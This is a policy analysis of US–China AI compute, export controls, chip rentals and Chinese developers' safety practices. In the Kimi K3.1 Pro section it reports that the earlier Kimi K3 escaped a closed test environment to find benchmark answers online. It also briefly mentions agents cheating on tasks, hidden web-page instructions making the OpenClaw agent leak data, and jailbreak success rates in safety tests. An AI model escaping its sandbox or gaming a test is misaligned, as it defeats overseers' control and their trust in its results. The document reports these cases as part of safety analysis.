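DeepSeek still plans to use Huawei chips. It reportedly intends to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). This one site would take about half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Together, the 160,000 chips would have roughly the computing power that Horinger has now.

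Other Chinese companies report more success with training. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, alongside leaked remarks about Huawei's systems by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. If Meituan is right, Chinese companies can already train large models without Nvidia chips, though size is a poor measure of how close a model is to the frontier.

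Much of Nvidia's software advantage comes from demanding customers who find faults for its engineers to fix. Export controls push Chinese laboratories onto Huawei's chips, which gives Huawei the same kind of help. Epoch AI thinks that this could improve Huawei's systems faster than their published specifications suggest, but that the process has barely begun and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

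### Smuggled and rented chips

Before the recent crackdowns, illegal imports made up for much of the shortfall in Chinese chip production. Huawei used a shell company to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC until 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). McGuire puts the number of processor dies at nearly 3 million. As of mid-2025, the shell company had supplied Huawei with more chips than China's own factories had.

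Renting Nvidia chips abroad became more popular among Chinese firms after the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that foreign data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The 2026 figure already exceeds Huawei's entire output for that year.

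All such estimates are uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers and apparently don't tell the US government either. The government therefore has a poor idea of how much compute it could cut off.

Renting chips matters most to young companies that own few. According to Parekh's summary of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China, and that compute was vital to training Kimi K3 this summer. After the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted foreign rentals in November 2026, Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

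Within days, the rule led bankers to stop work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It also led at least two companies that build servers with Nvidia chips to suspend deliveries to South-East Asia.

Washington had been slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. American agencies say they began investigating it in 2024, according to CNBC coverage listed by CFR. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note published on 2 December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau. The department also reportedly delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act.

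In November, leaks about Jensen Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive led him to resign as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, the same day the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities.

A foreign developer that broke a safety condition could reasonably expect similar delays, which weakens the threat to cut off supply even when the developer depends heavily on it.

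### Licensed chips that Beijing turned away

Chinese companies want more Nvidia chips than their government will let them have. Washington cleared about ten of them, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In July an American trade official said that very few of the chips had arrived in China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

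In early November, Reuters reported that Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to Kok and colleagues. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the shipment has roughly two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make this year. The US, by contrast, had approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for sale to China in six months, according to a House committee count reported by Reuters and listed by CFR. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China.

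Hutong Research estimates that Nvidia still had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. It is unclear why a government short of compute would refuse the best chips on offer.

McGuire argued in December 2025, before any H200 licences, that Beijing was almost certainly bluffing when it blocked the weaker H20, hoping to persuade Washington to approve better chips. President Trump did approve the better H200, and Beijing blocked that too. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, the next generation, but each chip it refuses deprives Chinese developers of more computing power.

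Another explanation, from Rhodium Group, is that Beijing is deliberately giving up American chips to guarantee customers for Chinese ones. A government with that aim will accept a shortage now to avoid being cut off later, and Washington's frequent reversals since 2025 give Beijing good reason to fear a cutoff. The H200 terms may also have deterred Beijing, since the chips must pass through an American laboratory and buyers must disclose who uses them.

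Whichever explanation is right, the refusal matters for the scarcity argument, which assumes that China wants the chips enough to accept safety requirements in exchange. Beijing has refused H200s that came with no safety requirements. The government seems to think that chips of that grade would harm its own chip industry more than they would benefit China. Chinese laboratories would probably accept some safety requirements to get the chips, but they don't decide what clears customs.

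Beijing blocked chip imports, but Chinese companies kept renting Nvidia chips abroad. The labs therefore needed rented compute, and their government had not stopped them from using it, so it made more sense to attach a safety condition to rented compute than to chip sales.

### Two scenarios for the compute gap

Rhodium Group modelled how two American policies would affect the gap between the AI compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with China, and Chinese companies may rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, which differ in how well China expands its own chip production.

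| Scenario | Compute gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

These ratios are far lower than the 25 to 1 ratio of Nvidia's production to Huawei's this year. They count chips that accumulated over several years and include Nvidia chips that Chinese firms bought, smuggled or rented. Chinese developers would have much less compute with only Chinese chips.

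By 2030, Chinese production matters at least as much as American policy. Under strict enforcement, the United States has a gap of 17 if Chinese factories struggle and 5 if they do well. Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that enforcement itself makes Chinese factories do better. If they were right, the gap would be 5 under either policy, because strict enforcement would lead to fast Chinese growth and a transactional policy would lead to slow growth. Strict enforcement would have given Washington a larger lead for a few years, but it would have lost the revenue and the customers.

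Evidence from 2026 suggests that this effect is weak in the short run, because Chinese chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill. SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Another Chinese customer turned away by Nvidia would therefore lengthen the queue without increasing chip output.

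Over four years, the extra money could pay for factories and memory plants. But the Chinese government pursues self-reliance even when Washington offers to sell, as it showed by refusing the H200s.

The scenarios also imply different times to bargain. If Chinese production grows quickly, Washington's advantage from strict enforcement peaks around 2027, and an offer of compute will be worth less each year after that. If production grows slowly, the advantage is still growing in 2030 and Washington loses nothing by waiting. American officials will have to choose when to bargain before they know how quickly production is growing. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing.

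### How far Chinese models trail

The United States has many times more compute than China, but its models are only a few months ahead. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the advanced democracies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but at parity with China in AI models.

Other researchers measure the lead in months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) finds the first date on which a closed model matched the best open-weight one. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks. DeepSeek's researchers also estimated the lead in October, in internal discussions that The Information reported.

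| Estimate | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model and best public closed model | 3 |
| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 average | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that open and closed models complete | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public tests | 4 to 6 |
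| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| McGuire, 2026 | Chinese and American models | 8 |

Some of the spread comes from when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it is smallest on release day.

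The choice of tests matters more. Developers can train on public benchmark questions or similar material, which makes their models score better than they would on unfamiliar problems. On private questions, which developers can't see in advance, the lag is about four months longer. Raschka uses an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and a different mix of tests could change his figure by months. Epoch AI's October report, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cybersecurity, and models can be close in general knowledge while one is much better at finding security flaws.

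Most of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Chinese, so for now the two comparisons give similar results. But the studies leave out Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private, and models that American companies have built but not released. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the real American lead longer than any figure in the table.

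A Chinese official could judge the country's need for American chips differently depending on whether the estimate is three months or eight. McGuire's estimate of eight months is credible for difficult tasks. Raschka's estimate of three months is a better guide to what the public can download, and so to how Chinese AI looks to ordinary users and politicians.

The lag has also changed over time. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind on release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. DeepSeek's 2025 releases showed that a Chinese lab could get close to the frontier under the controls, but the two measures conflict on whether China has been catching up since.

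### What Chinese laboratories say they lack

Chinese AI executives have named chips as their main problem for years. Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that money had never been an obstacle for DeepSeek and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". McGuire notes that the company repeated the point in its December 2025 technical paper on DeepSeek-V3.2. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (January 2026) reported that Chinese experts were playing down talk of overtaking the United States.

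The November rule brought more specific complaints. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that less access to advanced compute could slow development of a future Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data centre target. Alibaba was still assessing the effects, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

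These executives have reasons to blame chips, since an American ban is an easier explanation for a late product than their own mistakes. But admitting dependence on Nvidia is awkward when their government wants them to buy Chinese chips, and listed companies take a risk if they mislead investors. Their statements also fit the production figures.

American export controls are only part of the reason Chinese developers are short of computing power. Brookings, a Washington think tank, attributes the shortage at Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, to limited capital as well as the controls. In 2025, AI Frontiers cited media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be sitting unused, often because state-owned companies had bought them for political reasons and ran their data centres badly. DeepSeek can therefore have too few good chips while other organisations have too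 many poor ones.

### What would have happened without the controls

A small gap after four years of controls could mean that the controls failed, or that Chinese models would have caught up or moved ahead without them. Choosing between these explanations requires estimating how Chinese laboratories would have done with unrestricted access to chips.

AI Frontiers concluded that controls on chipmaking machines had greatly slowed China's chip industry. It argued that without American pressure on the Netherlands, SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019. SMIC would probably have bought many more and, with state support, might have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. The argument is persuasive because it starts from a specific sale that one decision stopped.

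The finding that the chip controls had little effect on models rests on a comparison of Chinese and American test scores. The scores show that Chinese laboratories kept up, but not how they would have done with ten times as many chips.

According to McGuire, the compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If capability depended only on compute, a developer with a sixth as much as the frontier developers would be 15 months behind them, the time compute takes to grow sixfold at that rate. A developer with a twelfth as much would be 21 months behind. This calculation is crude because national totals are a poor guide to how much compute one laboratory uses for one model, but the measured gap is well under 15 months. Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways.

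Stockpiles delay the effect of the chip controls. In 2024, two years after the controls began, China legally imported around a million chips that Nvidia had weakened to meet the rules. Those chips continued to work after Washington restricted further sales. A model released in 2026 may have been trained on hardware from two or three years earlier, and Huawei's 2026 chips still contain memory bought in 2024. So the current gap between Chinese and American developers partly reflects past rules, and the full effect of today's rules will show later.

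Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs so that it gains some of the other model's abilities. American companies pay for the compute that builds the original, and a Chinese laboratory can get some of the benefit for much less. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that the gap between Chinese and American models would widen from between three and six months to nine months if distillation became impossible. On that estimate, China depends heavily on continued access to American models to stay as close to the frontier as it is. A narrow gap may therefore be a sign of dependence, though critics of the controls usually read it as a sign of independence.

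Efficiency gains are harder to count for either side of the argument. A shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to train with fewer, and Chinese laboratories have found ways to do so. They might have found the same methods without the controls, since compute is expensive everywhere. When they publish a method, American laboratories can use it too, with many more chips, and the gap reopens.

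Amazon has no trouble buying chips legally, and its Ergo is the best American open-weight model. Yet by Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Having plenty of chips therefore does not guarantee a good open-weight model. This is weak evidence about the controls, because Amazon may have chosen to devote little of its compute to Ergo, whereas Kimi is Moonshot's main product.

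The next year may give better evidence. The limits on foreign rentals, Nvidia's halt to sales, and Anthropic and OpenAI's campaign against distillation all began between September and November 2026. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the wider gap won't show which of these caused it, though supporters of the controls will say that access to chips mattered all along. If the gap stays at three or four months, that would be much stronger evidence that Chinese developers can do without American supply, at least until their older chips wear out.

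### Needing chips without conceding anything for them

A large compute gap and a small capability gap affect different people in China. The compute gap affects laboratories every day, as they wait for chips, postpone models and limit how many customers they serve. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, for example, the company restricted access to its paid service, presumably because it lacked the compute to meet demand. Having fewer customers also leaves laboratories less revenue for the next model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that economics, more than ability, will decide how open models fare in the long run.

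The Chinese government sees competitive models and domestic chipmakers with full order books. In the worked example, this puts China's score for racing without American chips well above the 40 that made it willing to sign. McGuire himself thinks Beijing rejects limits because it believes it can close the gap. Tests that show Chinese models three months behind support that belief, even if distillation and old chip stockpiles explain much of the result.

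Leverage over individual companies could be stronger. A Maybank analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best with the November rule because they invested early in Chinese data centres and hardware. He thinks start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, since they would have to rent from their rivals. Moonshot makes the best open-weight model in the world. An American cloud provider that could offer it Blackwell chips in return for safety testing would have had something Moonshot badly needed. This arrangement would have worked only while Beijing tolerated it.

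The value of compute may also change as American laboratories increasingly use AI systems to do AI research, since each additional system needs chips. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether this will soon give the leader a decisive advantage or speed up progress only gradually. If the speedup is gradual, Chinese laboratories may continue to follow a few months behind with a fraction of the compute, and an offer of chips would remain worth fairly little to Beijing.

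If research comes to depend mainly on how many AI systems a country can run, a 12-fold compute gap could become a large capability gap within a year or two. Beijing would then need chips far more than it does now. But each chip Washington sold would also give up more of its lead, so China would have to concede more to get it.

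## What Chinese developers do about safety, and what moved them

Since 2023, Chinese developers have adopted new safety practices while the United States has tightened its controls on them. The United States never offered chips in return, so it did not win these changes by bargaining. American policy could still have influenced developers' practices indirectly, by making them more careful if they feared being cut off, or less careful if they were short of chips and time.

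### What the law requires

China has regulated chatbots since 2023, when the government issued its Interim Measures for generative AI. To offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Other binding rules also apply, including laws on data security and personal information and provisions on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media (Duan 2026, *China AI Note*).

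The assessment mostly covers what a chatbot says. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, people close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and officials have usually used it to mean public order. A model that avoids forbidden political topics can therefore satisfy the regulator and still help someone write malware.

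The law has few provisions on testing for such dangers. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on quick reports to the government. The Interim Measures also do not cover models that a company builds but does not offer to the public in China.

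Officials have begun to pay attention to more extreme risks. In September the regulator raised the dangers of losing control of AI and of AI being used in biology, according to Wagner and Lindblad (2026) in *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Beijing-based Concordia AI. The same month, the main standards body issued the third version of its safety guidance. But *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a clause on AI added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new legal duties.

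Access to American technology seems to have had no influence on the registration rules. They protect the state's control of information, which Beijing cared about long before the chip controls. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the rules' formula of equal emphasis on development and security to a 2014 speech by Xi Jinping.

### Pledges modelled on Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks, at what level it would consider them intolerable, and what it would do if it could not keep a model's risks below that level. The Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was among the first signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI, also Chinese start-ups, signed later.

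In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promises. Companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. As of June 2026, Z.ai had still not published a framework.

In December 2024, 17 companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed commitments that closely followed the Seoul text. An industry alliance belonging to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released the commitments. Companies renewed the pledge in Shanghai in July 2025 under China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, in a version with slightly more about frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign again and has given no public reason. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

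No American supplier asked for any of these pledges or rewarded them. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed international safety commitments in Seoul, the United States put the company on the Entity List for allegedly helping China's military modernisation. Other Chinese companies could conclude that signing such commitments offers no protection from American restrictions. Yet Z.ai kept cooperating with foreign safety researchers more than its Chinese rivals did, so the listing doesn't seem to have made it more secretive.

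### Tests by state-backed institutions

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also builds models, published the most detailed Chinese framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception by models, and models copying themselves. For each danger it sets a yellow line, which calls for stronger safeguards, and a red line, which calls for a halt to development or release. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line.

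Foreign work clearly influenced the laboratory's testing. The laboratory ran its tests with Britain's Inspect software, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on how close its methods had come to British and American ones. This influence depended on foreign researchers publishing their methods and Chinese researchers wanting to use them, not on chip sales.

Graylin and colleagues point out that the laboratory seems to have no legal power to demand early access to other companies' models. It also competes with some of the companies it might be asked to judge.

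CAICT runs a broader testing programme. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gives the results:

- People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts.
- 9.5 per cent of outputs could have done real harm without any changes.
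- The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced attempts to trick them.
- When asked to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they refused 53.7 per cent of the time.

CAICT did not say which two models were high risk, and it publishes most of its results anonymously. Customers therefore can't avoid the worst models, and the developers of those models suffer little embarrassment. Companies register for the tests and receive certificates, which gives a developer with a poor model a reason not to register.

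In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects. CAICT's November 2025 report had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely to happen soon.

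Chinese experts go further than the agencies they advise. A report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 proposed that countries share early warnings, and proposed emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments and stop a model's release. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. The Cyberspace Administration organises the conference, so the report may reach the officials who write the rules. But the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

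### How Chinese and American companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades leading AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

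| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- |
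| xAI | United States | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The five American companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese companies about 0.7. The American scores, from Anthropic to xAI, span about twice the gap between those averages. Every American company on the list could legally buy the best chips, as could Mistral, which came last.

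Chinese companies get their best ratings on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI. This area includes tests for harmful answers, which Chinese regulators care about most. The companies get their worst ratings on testing for dangerous abilities, which the law doesn't require. The panel thought Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings came more from the Chinese regulatory environment than from the companies' own leadership on safety.

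The index relies on public documents and a survey, so a company that tests its models privately without disclosing it gets little credit. Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Their low grades are good evidence that they disclose little, but weaker evidence that they do little about safety. Grades can also change for reasons unrelated to a company's conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, praised Z.ai for sharing more about its risk assessments and gave it a D. Z.ai's grade fell to D- in the next edition, which added two indicators.

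Concordia AI tests the models themselves. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives each model a risk index that combines how capable the model is in a dangerous field with how well its safeguards work there. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which describes an early round of results, found that the highest index had risen over the previous year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The index stayed low for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. For models by DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, it rose early and then declined, so Chinese developers reduced some risks while the chip controls were in force.

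Later rounds were less encouraging. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but models were no safer on loss of control. The second version of the platform launched in July, and its risk indices were several times higher, with several models past an important threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes in the tests, and some from models becoming more capable. A developer's risk index rises when its models' capabilities grow faster than their safeguards, even if the developer is working harder on safety than it did the year before.

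### Hacking skills removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and from the exercises used in later training, but kept general coding skills. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

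Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has to find and exploit real software flaws. The scores below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, already available | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

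The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they removed only about a sixth of what Moonshot had gained since K3, and the released model is still more than twice as good at hacking as its predecessor. A model that writes excellent code can work out a lot about how to break code, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the missing skills back in.

Moonshot kept to its stated aim. K3.1 Pro is slightly worse at hacking than DeepSeek's open model, and would have been better at it without the cuts. But the aim depends on what others have released, so if a rival publishes a more dangerous model, Moonshot could publish one just as dangerous and still claim to be following its policy.

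Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, finds this account unusually frank for a launch announcement. The account also describes the clearest case of a Chinese developer giving up performance for safety, so the developer's motive matters.

Several things could have moved Moonshot. In August, K3 had escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. American and British government testers had found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, although NIST, the American standards agency, rated it well below the best American models. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. About a week before the October launch, Beijing proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws. Those rules might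 have covered an open-weight model that was too good at generating malware or finding flaws.

The draft probably came too late to prompt the work, since Moonshot had to filter the data and train the model before the launch. But Chinese officials had been talking with technology companies for months about limiting foreign access to the best models, so Moonshot could have anticipated the rules. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* includes a comment that it is unclear whether Beijing's interest in such limits reflects worry about dangerous AI or about Chinese know-how leaking abroad.

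American pressure may also have contributed. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and the company was renting most of its Nvidia computing power outside China. A careful release would have been a sensible way to look less threatening. But the United States had not said that safer models would protect Moonshot's supply, and they did not protect it. The rule against foreign rentals took effect fifteen days after Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

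### Weighing the explanations

Domestic regulation best explains what Chinese developers do about safety. It accounts for registration, the testing of chatbots' answers, and the areas in which Chinese companies score best. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance rather than research, and already considered the rules a burden. Regulation also influences American companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. At least 12 companies had such frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

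Fear of incidents has made officials act quickly. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through China early in 2026, the industry ministry warned about flaws in it on 5 February. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and the Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. Standards officials drafted a guide to installing and running it safely. The 13 companies' pledge on agents came at about the same time as the first warning, but it was part of work that the industry alliance had started earlier, so it can't be attributed to OpenClaw.

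Imitation and scientific exchange best explain the voluntary commitments and Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which closely follow foreign precedents. American denial may have harmed that exchange. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the main meeting places for Chinese AI researchers, on the Entity List. Researchers may still talk to people there, but AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage them because the limits on discussing technical subjects are unclear. Nobody has counted how many meetings or joint papers the listing has prevented.

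Reputation abroad gives some companies a commercial reason to act on safety. Chinese customers pay little for text chatbots, so the laboratories increasingly rely on foreign revenue, and a foreign bank or hospital is likely to ask about safeguards before it adopts a Chinese model. This incentive is probably strongest for companies that sell access online and weaker for those that let people download their models for free. DeepSeek is world-famous but has no conventional business model, and it received one of the lowest grades in the index.

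Export controls may have changed safety practices indirectly by encouraging open-weight releases. Kristy Loke, a contributor to the Asia Society account, argues that American restrictions since 2018 helped persuade Beijing to centre its technology strategy on openness. A laboratory with too few chips to serve many customers also loses less by giving its model away. Once weights are public, safeguards are easier to remove and the developer cannot recall a flawed model, so if the controls did encourage open releases, they made Chinese models harder to keep safe. But Graylin thinks commerce drives openness more than politics does, and DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave its rivals an obvious commercial reason to publish their weights too.

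The most recent practices fit several of these explanations. In autumn 2026 Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and DeepSeek described how it discourages agents from cheating on their tasks. All three companies faced American restrictions, new official warnings at home and closer attention from abroad, so the timing alone can't separate their effects.

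### Whether a shortage of chips crowds out safety work

Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that American controls make Chinese AI less safe. They argued that a lab with too few chips uses them to build better models and cuts corners on testing, and that Washington would let China have more compute if it really cared about safety.

Chip restrictions could plausibly reduce safety work. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes compute, especially when testers let agents work for hours and repeat each attempt many times. Engineers adapting models to Huawei's chips also have less time for safety, and a company that is behind feels more pressure to release quickly.

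There is no direct evidence that chip scarcity is reducing safety work at Chinese laboratories. None has published the share of its compute that goes to safety, or shown that the share fell when chips became scarce. The people making the claim want the controls lifted, so they have an interest in believing that they would do more testing if they could buy more chips.

The available comparisons suggest compute is a minor factor. Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and Z.ai is a start-up, yet their scores are almost identical. xAI, whose parent company SpaceX has the largest AI data centre in the world, scores below both. Moonshot, which depends heavily on rented chips, still trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts and tested it against the one it released.

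Much of the safety work that Chinese companies have not done needs hardly any chips. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and the index recommends that all three set out who is responsible for safety decisions. Z.ai and Alibaba also have no public whistleblowing policy. A few people could write these documents in a month. A supplier offering compute could make them an obvious condition, because writing them would take nothing away from the buyer's research.

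Plentiful chips have not produced uniform practice in the United States either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds large differences between companies' published policies. For example, xAI and the coding start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Nvidia's policy covers risks in particular industries as well as catastrophes. Although they had more compute than any Chinese laboratory has ever had, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

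## Withholding the models themselves

Foreign developers also want access to American companies' best models. The companies run these models on computers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore decide who may open an account, whereas Beijing could stop H200 chips at the border.

### How a model differs from a chip

A hosted model meets two of the conditions for leverage better than a chip does. The supplier can withdraw it at once, while an installed chip would keep running. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and began switching off two models for every customer.

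The supplier can also see how customers use the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 that month, it insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The company admitted that this hurt it with customers. The rule is a small example of conditional access, because customers had to accept it to use Fable 5.

Buyers depend on access to American frontier models much less than on access to chips, because anyone can download a model that trails the American frontier by a few months. A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up a supplier's powers, since it cannot switch off copies or see how they are used.

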